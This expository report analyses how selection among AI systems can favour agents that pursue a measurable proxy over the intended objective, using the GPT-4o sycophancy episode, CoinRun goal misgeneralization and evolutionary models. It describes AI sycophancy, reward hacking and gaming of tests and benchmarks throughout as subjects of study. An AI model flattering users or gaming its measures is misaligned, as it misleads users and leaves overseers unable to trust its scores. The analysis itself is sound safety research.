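# Whether selection among AI systems favors competent pursuit of the wrong objective

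## Proxies, populations and what selection needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence usually make many versions of a system, copy the ones that do well, drop the rest, and build the next round from the survivors. Biologists call this kind of process selection, and they have long had mathematics for predicting which types it spreads. In AI, doing well usually means scoring well on a measure that only partly tracks what people want. Selection could then spread systems that are very good at the measure and crowd out systems that would detect a faulty measure and change course.

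In this report, the *intended objective* is what the people who build or use a system want from it. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for that objective, such as a benchmark score, a user rating or a sale. The *selector* is whoever or whatever determines which systems get copied, such as a developer, a market, a test suite or another AI.

### A chatbot that won its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe how the company chose it, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidates from slightly different training recipes. OpenAI used evaluations of intelligence and safety to narrow these to a handful, then ran an A/B test, which compares versions on live users. Users preferred the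 answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off, too eager to flatter and to prolong the conversation. OpenAI went with the metrics and released HH on April 25. Users complained at once about absurd flattery, and three days later the company began to withdraw it.

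OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's standard evaluations as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before launch tracked sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. User approval therefore influenced both the model's training and its selection, so the episode cannot show how much selection contributed by itself. It does show that a selector set aside a direct, though informal, check on the intended objective because its metrics looked good.

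The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. OpenAI went back to a March version, GG, which was also too flattering. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. This resembles what geneticists call hitchhiking, where an unwanted trait persists because it is inherited along with useful ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes flattery as common in general-purpose systems.

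### Competent pursuit of the wrong objective

In a video game, one change to the level can separate the proxy from the intended objective and show which one the system follows, which is harder to do with a chatbot. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, using reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program so that it collects more reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The training levels varied in layout, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, the researchers moved the coin to random reachable places. The agent still dodged and jumped as well as before, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

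During training, reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right. To test whether it was instead heading for the end wall, the team made that wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The score alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up on the same game, a standard agent collected the displaced coin in 59 percent of levels, which looks like partial success, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5 percent. The standard agent picked up the coin only when it happened to lie in its way, so its small advantage plausibly came from avoiding lava and monsters better.

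*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) replicated the coin result, and *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a version with language models. The correct answer to every training question was in position A, and the models learned to pursue that position even though every label was true. Further training on unbiased questions reversed the shift, though unevenly.

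Langosco and colleagues distinguish this failure, which they call goal misgeneralization, from incompetence. They compare two explanations of the path an agent takes, written τ: that a goal-directed agent produced it, or that an unoptimized "device" did. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low but p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ), meaning that the path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and then got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, as they acknowledge, so for realistic systems the definition is more useful as a concept than as a test.

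Exploiting a misspecified reward is a different fault, in which the agent scores high because its trainers wrote down the wrong reward. The coin reward was right, and the coin agent scored badly on it once the coin moved. HH looks more like a case of misspecification, because it earned approval and approval was a poor guide to usefulness. A trainer needs to know which fault is present, since misspecification calls for a better reward and the coin agent's fault calls for more varied training. Selection can spread both faults, since a flatterer wins when ratings decide, and an agent that always runs right wins as long as the test levels keep the coin on the right.

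### What a rare test case can and cannot catch

More varied training did help in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made agents far more likely to go for it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when such revealing levels are even rarer, and whether a training method can seek them out.

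Their first theorem follows from simple arithmetic. A level is distinguishing if a system can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose distinguishing levels make up a share α of training, and returns are scaled to run from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. Real training stops near the optimum, say within ε of it, so it can accept this policy if α ≤ ε. If distinguishing levels make up a larger share β in deployment, and the policy loses more than C on each, its average return there is more than βC below the best possible.

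The remedy is to train the policy to minimize its worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return in a level and the return the policy gets. An adversary keeps choosing levels where regret is high, and the policy learns to reduce it. If a mouse in a maze runs to the corner where the cheese usually lies, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere. By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the optimum on this criterion comes within ε of the best return however the mix of levels changes, provided the adversary could have chosen those levels.

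In practice the gains were large but incomplete. The team built three maze tasks and varied α from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Standard training failed in two of the tasks until about 10 percent of levels were distinguishing, and in the third it succeeded from 1 percent. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 percent. The strongest adversary, when given the exact best score for each level, succeeded at every nonzero share tested in all three tasks. But in a task with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than standard training when it had to estimate the best score from experience, because the agent rarely reached a high score and the estimates were biased. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual levels, which requires somebody to know what is wanted there.

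The arithmetic of the first theorem also applies to a selector that compares finished systems. If the cases that would distinguish a good system from one that pursues a proxy are rarer than the noise in the scores, the scores will not separate them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for honesty. An agent that reports its beliefs and an agent that predicts what human evaluators will accept give the same answers wherever the evaluators are right. So no training strategy that depends on behavior alone can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback during training. Both results concern what can happen, and neither establishes how often selection favors the wrong objective.

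### The three conditions for selection

Biologists usually trace the conditions for selection to Richard Lewontin. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) quotes and refines his formulations. Members of a population must differ in some trait (*variation*), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated members (*inheritance*), and some variants must leave more offspring than others (*differential copying*). Variation need not be random, and selection by a breeder counts as well as natural selection, although researchers dispute how far human choice keeps selection among AI systems directed at the intended objective.

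*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the conditions to AI and interprets inheritance broadly, so that even a model trained from scratch inherits if its developers reuse the architecture, data and training environments of an earlier success. Three settings meet the conditions in different ways: deploying competing versions, merging the learned weights of several models into one, and retraining, in which a model's filtered outputs become training data for its successor.

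| | Deployment | Merging | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Versions with different training recipes, data or instructions | Different parent models and mixing proportions | Different outputs, from one model or several |
| Inheritance | Exact copies of the chosen version, and successors built on it | The merged model's weights come from its parents | The successor learns to imitate the outputs it trains on |
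| Differential copying | Users, buyers and launch decisions favor some versions | High-scoring merges become the next parents | A filter or a rating keeps some outputs and drops others |

Here, a system's *fitness* is the number of copies or successors it gets in the next generation, regardless of its value to people. A *lineage* is a system together with its copies and successors. Hendrycks points out that a product can gain adoption by being useful or by only appearing useful, and adoption gained either way counts equally toward fitness.

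Counting by generations assumes that all lineages have the same generation time, and often they do not. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of two types of organism that both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. Each individual leaves two offspring, so counting offspring shows no difference in fitness. But the first type doubles daily while the second grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, a day, so the first takes over. A model family with more frequent releases could gain on an equally popular rival in the same way.

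Removal alone is weaker than selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which disease kills one type faster and nobody reproduces, and he largely accepts the view that such culling is only part of selection. When a company withdraws a bad model, it changes the mix of models in use today, but the effect on later models depends on which ones the company builds from.

### Fixed-proxy and revising agents

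The worry about selection concerns competition between two types of system. A *fixed-proxy agent* keeps pursuing the same proxy whether or not it still tracks the intended objective. The coin-game agent of Langosco and colleagues is an example, since it ran right wherever the coin lay. A *revising agent* uses some of its capacity to check its proxy, and changes course when the proxy no longer tracks the intended objective. *CoinRun* describes an agent close to this type, called ACE (short for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). ACE kept learning in the test levels, where it received no reward information, and the study counts the result as correct generalization.

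Suppose a coding assistant gets a good rating whenever a programmer accepts its suggestion. A fixed-proxy version writes code that programmers accept. A revising version also checks whether the accepted code worked, and when acceptance no longer predicts this, it starts aiming for working code instead. This takes more computing time and probably lowers its ratings, since it will sometimes tell programmers things they don't want to hear. If selection is based only on acceptances, the extra effort doesn't make the revising version more likely to be copied.

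Revision also does not always improve an agent. The keys-and-chests result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that a correction based on a biased estimate can do more harm than no correction. Their result concerns a training method, but the same lesson applies to revising agents. Revision helps to the extent that the agent's check is closer to the intended objective than its proxy is.

### How a population changes when its members do not

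Training changes a model, while selection can change what the typical model pursues without changing any individual model. Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, call the first kind of change transformational and the second variational. Stars evolve by transformation, because each star goes through the same life history. Lamarck thought species did too, with every giraffe stretching its own neck. Darwin proposed that individuals differ and that the proportions of the types shift.

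Suppose a population has five fixed-proxy agents and five revising agents. If each fixed-proxy agent gets three successors of its own type and each revising agent gets two, the next generation has 15 fixed-proxy agents and 10 revising ones, which raises the fixed-proxy share from 50 to 60 percent. After another round the counts are 45 and 20, and the share is 69 percent. The replicator equation generalizes this calculation. No agent changes its objective in this process, so an auditor could detect the shift only by counting the whole population, not by following any single lineage from start to finish.

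Real AI development mixes the two kinds of change. In the GPT-4o case, the thumbs-up signal transformed a model during training, and the choice of HH from a few final candidates was selection. Selection probably also happened earlier. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them, and each adjustment in this update had "looked beneficial individually".

Levins and Lewontin also argue that organisms change the conditions that select them, rather than passively solving problems set by a fixed environment. Chatbots may do the same. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. The old model had probably helped shape the taste by which those users judged the new one. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version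 was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

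## Competition between fixed-proxy and revising agents

The replicator equation extends the successor count in the ten-agent example to any number of types and generations. If each generation replaces the one before it, then for every type i

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · wᵢ / w̄

Here xᵢ is type i's share of the current population, xᵢ′ is its successors' share of the next generation, and wᵢ is the average fitness of its members. The average fitness of the whole population, weighted by each type's share, is w̄ = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … . A type's share grows if its fitness is above w̄ and shrinks if it is below. In the ten-agent example, w̄ was 2.5, so the fixed-proxy share rose from 0.5 to 0.5 × 3 / 2.5 = 0.6.

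Baez (2021) derives the continuous-time version in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*. There, a type's fitness wᵢ is its growth rate, and its share xᵢ changes at the rate xᵢ(wᵢ − w̄). The discrete form fits AI systems better because they usually come in releases or rounds.

Dividing the equation for one type by the equation for another cancels w̄. Each generation therefore multiplies the ratio of their shares by the ratio of their fitnesses, so a small constant advantage compounds. Anything that multiplies every fitness by the same factor, such as a doubling of the number of systems in use, does not change the shares. The lecture notes *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018) conclude that when two types have constant fitnesses, the fitter one eventually dominates if any of it was present at the start.

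### Two types and the weight on outcomes

Whether fixed-proxy or revising agents are fitter depends on what the selector rewards. The following illustrative model was made for this report, and its numbers are invented. It uses the earlier example of a coding assistant rated on whether programmers accept its code.

Let d be the share of tasks on which the proxy and the intended objective diverge, meaning that the code programmers prefer to accept does not work. A fixed-proxy agent gets the full proxy score on every task but fails the intended objective on the divergent ones. A revising agent notices the problem and writes working code on every task, but checking uses some of its capacity and lowers its score on both measures by c. On the divergent tasks, it also loses g per task from its proxy score, because programmers reject some working code.

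| | Proxy score | Score on the intended objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-proxy agent | 1 | 1 − d |
| Revising agent | 1 − c − dg | 1 − c |

The *outcome weight*, a, is the share of fitness that depends on the intended objective. The rest, 1 − a, depends on the proxy. The fitnesses are then

fixed-proxy: a(1 − d) + (1 − a) = 1 − ad

revising: a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − c − dg) = 1 − c − (1 − a)dg

Revising agents spread if their fitness is higher, which requires ad > c + (1 − a)dg. The left side is what the fixed-proxy agent loses through its failures, and the right side is what the revising agent loses through its checking and its unpopular answers. Collecting the terms in a gives the condition

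a > (c + dg) / (d(1 + g))

This threshold is below 1 exactly when c < d, which is also exactly when the revising agent does better on the intended objective. So whenever revision helps, selection would favor it at some outcome weight, though that weight may have to be large.

When c = 0.05, d = 0.2 and g = 0.3, the threshold is 0.11/0.26, or about 0.42, so revising agents become more common only if outcomes determine at least 42 percent of fitness. If the proxy fails on 10 percent of tasks instead of 20, the threshold rises to 0.62, because checking lowers fitness by the same amount but catches fewer failures. It is therefore harder for revising agents to compete when the proxy rarely fails, even though each failure does just as much damage.

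Reducing the resources needed for checking lowers the threshold only up to a point. The threshold is the sum of g/(1 + g) and c/(d(1 + g)), and only the second term falls to zero when checking requires no resources. With g = 0.3, the first term leaves a floor of about 0.23. Below that floor, revising agents lose no matter how few resources their checks need or how often the proxy fails, because each correction loses them more in approval than they gain from the better outcome.

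### The takeover in numbers

When a = 0.2, the fixed-proxy agent has a fitness of 0.96 and the revising agent 0.902, so each generation multiplies the ratio of fixed-proxy to revising agents by about 1.064. If fixed-proxy agents start as 1 percent of the population, they reach half of it when the ratio has grown from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln 99 / ln 1.064, or about 74 generations.

| Generation | Fixed-proxy share | Mean proxy score | Mean fitness | Mean score on the intended objective |
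|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.949 |
| 25 | 5% | 0.895 | 0.905 | 0.943 |
| 50 | 19% | 0.910 | 0.913 | 0.922 |
| 74 | 50% | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.982 | 0.951 | 0.824 |
| 150 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.801 |

A selector monitoring the proxy would see steady improvement while the share of work that serves its users falls from about 95 to 80 percent. The decline starts slowly, with the intended score dropping by less than 0.03 in the first 50 generations and by almost 0.10 in the next 50.

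Real selection is often much stronger than in the model, which assigns copies in proportion to score, so the 74 generations should not be read as a forecast. OpenAI, for example, released the single winner of its A/B test to all users. If copies were proportional to the tenth power of the score, fixed-proxy agents would reach half the population in 8 generations. The threshold would stay at 0.42 because it depends only on which type scores higher. That makes it the more robust of the two results, although it still depends on the assumption that outcomes and proxy add together.

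### Why usefulness falls: the Price equation

The average fell only because the mix of agents changed. The Price equation, an identity George Price published in 1970, gives the size and direction of such changes in the average of any trait. Frank (2012) derives it in a few lines in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Let zᵢ be the value of some trait for type i, and let zᵢ′ be its average value among the successors of type i, whatever those successors are like. Writing Σ for a sum over all types, the population average is z̄ = Σxᵢzᵢ now and Σxᵢ′zᵢ′ in the next generation. Subtract the old average from the new one, then add and subtract Σxᵢ′zᵢ:

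Δz̄ = Σ(xᵢ′ − xᵢ)zᵢ + Σxᵢ′(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

*Causal attribution by the chain rule* treats this as a product rule for finite differences, like the one for derivatives. An average is a sum of shares times values, so a change in either can change the average.

By the replicator equation, xᵢ′ − xᵢ equals xᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1). Putting this into the sum over changing shares turns it into (Σxᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄)/w̄. The expression in brackets is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when members with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The Price equation is then

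Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where E is the population average and Δz is the difference between successors and their parent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the covariance part selection and the other part transmission. If copies are perfect, Δz is zero and only selection remains.

The trait here is V, the score on the intended objective. With a fixed-proxy share of x, the covariance of fitness and V is x(1 − x) times the difference in fitness (0.96 − 0.902 = 0.058) times the difference in V (0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15). At x = 0.5 that is about −0.0022, and dividing by the mean fitness of 0.931 gives a fall in mean V of 0.0023 in one generation. At x = 0.01 the fall is only about 0.0001. The decline starts slowly because x(1 − x) is small when nearly all agents are of one type.

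The equation also locates the cause. Fitness is aV + (1 − a)P, where P is the proxy score, so

Cov(w, V) = a·Var(V) + (1 − a)·Cov(P, V)

The variance of V is never negative, so the part of fitness that depends on outcomes can only raise usefulness. Usefulness can fall only if the proxy and the intended objective covary negatively among the systems being compared, and strongly enough to outweigh this effect. In the example, after dividing out the common factor x(1 − x), outcomes contribute +0.0045 and the proxy −0.0132. Setting the sum to zero and solving for a again gives the threshold of 0.42.

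The covariance is negative even though this proxy is right on 80 percent of tasks. On those tasks, the two types of agent differ only in the effort spent checking. Nearly all the differences that selection can act on come from that effort and from the other 20 percent of tasks, where pleasing the programmer conflicts with writing working code. The same could happen with a benchmark that tracks usefulness well across strong and weak models. Among a few finalists of similar ability, differences in score may come mostly from flattery or tricks specific to the test. Evidence that a proxy is valid in general therefore doesn't establish whether a particular round of selection will favor the more useful agents.

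Biologists disagree about how much the Price equation explains. Frank quotes the biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" and warn that it can be mistaken for a model. Critics have also compared it to advising a footballer to win by scoring more goals than the other team. Gardner replies that this is exactly what a child learning football needs to know, and that the equation is useful for defining selection rather than predicting change. The critics have a point here, because the prediction of a fall came from the replicator equation and the assumed fitnesses. The Price equation alone could not have produced the table, because it needs a new covariance every generation. It does explain why the fall happens, and that explanation holds for any number of types.

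Frank notes that anyone who knows two successive populations, and which members descend from which, can work backwards to the fitnesses. A developer that recorded which candidates became the basis for later ones, and carefully audited how useful each was, could therefore calculate whether its selection has favored usefulness.

### Fisher's theorem

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection: the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. It follows from the Price equation if the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, so with perfect copying and constant fitnesses

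Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄

Variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness never falls, and it rises whenever fitnesses differ. In the example at x = 0.5, the variance is 0.00084 and mean fitness rises by 0.0009 in one generation.

Fisher's wording omits the division by w̄. In *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025) therefore consider the theorem incorrect for fitness in its most natural sense, the number of successors per generation. It is exact for the continuous growth rate, which is the logarithm of that number and the quantity Fisher had in mind. The correction matters little for this question because it changes only how fast mean fitness rises.

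The theorem's guarantee covers only fitness, whose covariance with itself is never negative. The covariance of usefulness with fitness can have either sign, so usefulness can fall as fitness rises. The theorem has nonetheless encouraged a picture of selection as hill climbing. *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems* (2017) recounts that the geneticist Sewall Wright imagined mean fitness as a surface with peaks toward which selection leads a population. For AI, a rising fitness curve can look like progress even when users are worse off. At a = 0.2, the population climbs to the top of its hill, at 0.96, but users would have been better off if it had stayed at the bottom. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) similarly says that where human utility differs from fitness, fitness determines the course of evolution.

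Baez proves more generally that the variance in fitness equals the square of the speed at which the population's composition changes, no matter how the fitness of each type depends on the numbers of the others. Speed here is measured by a standard distance between probability distributions. Variance in fitness therefore always brings change, but the change need not be an improvement, even in fitness.

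### When fitnesses change

The two-type model keeps both fitnesses constant. If they change, Fisher's guarantee no longer holds, because the rate of change of mean fitness also includes a term that Baez writes as the average change in the fitnesses themselves. This term can be large and negative.

Suppose fixed-proxy agents make up almost the whole population, with mean fitness near 0.96, and the proxy then gets worse, with d rising from 0.2 to 0.4. The fixed-proxy agent's fitness drops to 0.92 and its score on the intended objective to 0.60. The revising agent's fitness also falls, to 0.854, because it now gives more unpopular answers. Mean fitness has fallen, yet selection favors the fixed-proxy agent more strongly than before. The worse proxy does not give revising agents the advantage here because the outcome weight of 0.2 is below the floor of 0.23.

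If a developer raises the selector's outcome weight to 0.6, fitness becomes 0.88 for fixed-proxy agents and 0.926 for revising agents, so selection favors the revising agents instead. Fitness may also depend on how common each type is, or vary with shocks that hit all copies of a system at once. In either case, comparing two constant fitness values is no longer enough to determine which type prevails.

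### When copies differ from their parents

The model also assumes that every successor is the same type as its parent. But training can produce a revising successor from a fixed-proxy parent, or the reverse, and the transmission term of the Price equation measures the effect of these changes.

Suppose a = 0.2 again, but in each generation developers catch 3 percent of the fixed-proxy successors and turn them into revising agents, whose successors are also revising agents. Selection still favors fixed-proxy agents, but their effective growth factor is now 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.931. Their share grows until the population's mean fitness is also 0.931, which happens when they make up half the population. The mean score on the intended objective then settles at about 0.87, where selection lowers it by 0.0023 per generation and the corrections raise it by the same amount. If developers could convert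 just over 6 percent per generation, fixed-proxy agents would die out even though they are fitter.

This is one case of a general formula. Ahmed and colleagues show that when copying errors can only do harm, mean fitness settles at the fitness of the best type multiplied by the chance of copying without a harmful error. They checked the formula by simulating a population that began with a million members, using mutation rates reported for influenza. With a best fitness of 1 and an error rate of 20 percent, mean fitness averaged 0.800 over the last 2,000 of 4,000 generations.

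Copying errors can also turn revising agents into fixed-proxy agents, so the threshold alone is not a reliable guide. If a = 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.42, but 3 percent of the revising agents' successors lose the habit of checking, perhaps because further training on ratings wears it away, revising agents settle at only about 40 percent of the population. If the loss exceeds 5 percent per generation, they disappear. The selector therefore has to favor revision by enough to offset its loss in copying. Harris describes the biological counterpart, survival of the flattest, in which a less fit type whose offspring mostly remain viable displaces a fitter type whose offspring often do not.

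### When scores are noisy

In the replicator equation, each type gets exactly the share of copies expected from its fitness. Real selection relies on noisy scores and often on only a few candidates, so luck also affects the outcome, most of all while a type is rare. If the number of successors per agent follows a Poisson distribution, a single fixed-proxy agent entering a large, stable population of revising agents has only about a 12 percent chance of founding a lasting lineage, even with its 6 percent fitness advantage. The equation describes the lineages that survive this early stage.

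*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how measurement noise affects a language model that is updated by repeatedly testing several candidate changes and keeping the one with the best measured result. It uses the breeder's equation, R = h²S, which animal and plant breeders use to predict the response to selection (R) from how far the chosen parents exceed the average (S). Here h² is the fraction of the variation in measured gains that reflects real differences. If h² is one half, a candidate that measured 4 points above its round's average is expected to be only 2 points above it.

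Measurement noise can make harmful changes look good. In one of the paper's examples, a change lowers true performance by e, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. The change passes the test about 16 percent of the time. When it passes, the measured result overstates the true one by about 1.53e on average, so the developer sees a gain of roughly half of e instead of a loss of e.

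More careful measurement fixes the problem of noise, but not the problem in the two-type model. Noise blurs the ranking of candidates without favoring either type. If the outcome weight is below the threshold and only top scorers get copied, measuring the proxy more precisely makes the fixed-proxy agents win faster.

### When new types appear

The replicator equation only changes the shares of existing types, so a type whose share reaches zero never returns. Raising the outcome weight late is therefore less effective. After 150 generations at a = 0.2, revising agents make up less than 1 percent of the population. If a developer then raised the outcome weight to 0.6, revising agents in a large population would take about 93 generations to recover to half. A pool of 50 systems would probably have none left, and raising the weight could not bring them back. Developers can restore an old version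 if they kept it, which biological populations cannot do.

New types of agent can also overturn the result, even if the selector stays the same. Suppose someone builds a revising agent that has a checking cost of 0.01 instead of 0.05 and explains its unpopular answers better, so that g falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Its threshold is about 0.14. At a = 0.2 its fitness is 0.974, and it would displace the fixed-proxy agents that beat the earlier revising agent.

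But fixed-proxy agents can innovate too. A new one might raise its proxy score to 1.1 while its score on the intended objective drops to 0.5. Its fitness would be 0.98, enough to beat both. Ahmed and colleagues note that when beneficial changes keep arriving alongside harmful ones, fitness keeps rising and the population never reaches equilibrium. Whether usefulness also rises then depends on whether it is easier to find changes that improve the intended objective or changes that raise the proxy score at its expense.

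## How much effort a population comes to spend on the proxy

The two-type model divides agents into those that check their proxy and those that never do, but real systems also differ by degree. One coding assistant might spend a tenth of its effort on making its code look acceptable, with confident comments and tidy formatting, and another might spend half. A replicator equation with a separate type for every possible amount of effort would be unwieldy. Adaptive dynamics instead tracks a single number, the trait value nearly the whole population shares, and repeatedly tests whether a rare variant with a slightly different value can spread.

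### Following a trait one invasion at a time

Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues (1998) set out the standard method in *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching*. It starts with a population of *residents* that all have the same trait value, x. A *mutant* appears with a slightly different value, y. While the mutant is rare, it has no noticeable effect on its surroundings, so its success depends on conditions the residents have created. Its growth rate under those conditions is its *invasion fitness*, s(y, x). The residents' numbers have settled, so their growth rate, s(x, x), is zero.

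If s(y, x) is negative, the mutant dies out. If it is positive, the mutant can spread, and it replaces the residents unless they can grow again once rare. After a replacement, y becomes the new resident value and the procedure repeats.

When mutations are small, the direction in which the trait changes depends only on the slope of s(y, x) with respect to y at y = x. This slope is the *selection gradient*, D(x). The trait increases where D(x) is positive and decreases where it is negative, until it nears a *singular point*, a value x* where the gradient is zero.

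Evolution does not necessarily stop at a singular point. The point is *convergence stable* if small steps lead toward it from both sides, which requires D(x) to fall as x rises. It is *evolutionarily stable* if no nearby mutant can invade a population already there, which requires s(y, x*) to have a maximum at y = x*. A point can have either property without the other. If it is only evolutionarily stable, a population there would stay, but a population elsewhere would never reach it by small steps. If it is only convergence stable, selection draws the population in and then splits it into two diverging groups, a process called *evolutionary branching*.

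*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Adaptive Dynamics* (Brännström, Johansson and Von Festenberg, 2013) illustrates the method with migratory birds. Birds outnumber nesting territories, and early arrivals are more likely to get a territory. But a bird that has a territory raises the most young if it arrives on a later date, x_opt, when the weather is milder and insects are plentiful. If competitive ability falls exponentially with arrival time at rate a, and breeding success follows a bell curve of width σ around x_opt, the singular point is x* = x_opt − aσ², which is stable in both senses. If a is 0.05 per day and σ is 10 days, the birds come to arrive five days too early. They would all breed better if they all waited, but a bird that waited alone would probably lose its territory.

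### Exploitation and scrutiny

The following model is an illustration made for this report, with invented numbers. The trait x is the share of effort that an agent spends exploiting the proxy, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). In a population with trait x, an agent with trait y gets the payoff

by − ky²/2 − hxy

Here b is the gain from exploitation and k sets its diminishing returns, since the first tricks usually bring in more than the tenth. The last term represents scrutiny. As exploitation becomes common, users grow suspicious and developers add checks, and this hurts an agent in proportion to how much it exploits the proxy itself. The parameter h is the rate at which scrutiny rises. Subtracting the residents' payoff gives the invasion fitness:

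s(y, x) = b(y − x) − k(y² − x²)/2 − hx(y − x)

Its slope with respect to y is b − ky − hx. Setting y = x gives the selection gradient, D(x) = b − (k + h)x, which is zero at

x* = b/(k + h)

This point is convergence stable when k + h is positive. The second derivative of s with respect to y is −k, so the point is evolutionarily stable when k is positive.

When b = k = h = 1 and the population is at x = 0.2, a mutant at x = 0.25 has an invasion fitness of about 0.029, so it can spread. Further small increases succeed until the population reaches x = 0.5, where mutants at 0.45 and 0.55 both have an invasion fitness of −0.00125 and die out.

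With b = k = 1, the population ends at full exploitation if h = 0, at 0.5 if h = 1, at 0.2 if h = 4 and at 0.1 if h = 9. No finite h brings exploitation to zero, because this kind of scrutiny fades as exploitation becomes rare, so the first agent to cheat gets the full gain b. A penalty that applied no matter how rare exploitation was would reduce b itself and, if large enough, could eliminate exploitation.

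The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) predicts that populations of self-modifying agents will converge on near-perfect exploitation of any flaw in the measure that selects them. In this model, that happens when h = 0. The prediction is much weaker if the people running the selection notice the exploitation and respond.

Selection also pushes exploitation past the level that is best for the agents themselves. When h = 1 and every agent has trait x, each agent's payoff is x − 1.5x². The payoff peaks at 0.167 when x = 1/3, but selection keeps raising x to 0.5, where the payoff is only 0.125. Fisher's theorem does not guarantee rising fitness here, because each agent's fitness depends on what the others do. As with the birds, any agent that held back alone would do worse than its rivals.

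Experiments with language models have produced a similar conflict. In the game studied in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), the members of a small group must together contribute enough to reach a shared target. When the population was a single group, selection by payoff favored the model that contributed least. In one high-risk setting, groups reached the target in 47 percent of games when models were chosen by payoff, compared with 76 percent when they were chosen at random. In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection at moderate and high risk favored a different model. Selection can therefore have different results in a small population than in the large one that adaptive dynamics assumes.

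### When the population splits

Exploitation can also have increasing returns. A system might gain very little from gaming a test until it has learned most of the test's format, and then gain a lot. In the model, k is negative in this case.

With b = 1, k = −1 and h = 3, the singular point is again 0.5. The selection gradient is 1 − 2x, so the population moves toward 0.5 from either side. But once it gets there, invasion fitness is

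s(y, 0.5) = (y − 0.5)²/2

which is positive for every y except 0.5. Agents that exploit slightly more and agents that exploit slightly less can both invade.

Suppose the population now contains agents at 0.4 and agents at 0.6. Either type would grow if it became rare, so neither eliminates the other. Geritz and colleagues show that, near a branching point like this one, a mutant can invade only if it falls below the lower type or above the higher one, and that each successful invasion drives out whichever type is now in the middle. The two groups therefore move apart until one spends no effort on exploitation and the other spends all of its effort on it.

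Let p be the share of full exploiters. Their payoff is 1.5 − 3p, while agents that don't exploit get zero. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.5, so the two types settle at equal shares. If exploiters become more common than that, scrutiny makes their payoff negative and their share falls. If they become rarer, their payoff is positive and their share grows. An agent that exploits halfway gets −0.125 and dies out. No third type can coexist with these two, because with h and p fixed the payoff is a quadratic function of y, which takes the same value at no more than two points.

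A market like this would seem to reward both honesty and exploitation, even though every agent in the model faces the same payoff rule. Seeing both succeed therefore doesn't show that the market serves two kinds of customer. Honest agents do as well as exploiters only because there are enough exploiters to attract heavy scrutiny. If a regulator removed all the exploiters and changed nothing else, the next one to appear would get a payoff of 1.5, while everyone else would get zero.

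An auditor could easily miss the split, because average exploitation is 0.5 both before and after it. The auditor would need to look at the whole distribution to see that half of the agents end up putting no effort into the intended objective.

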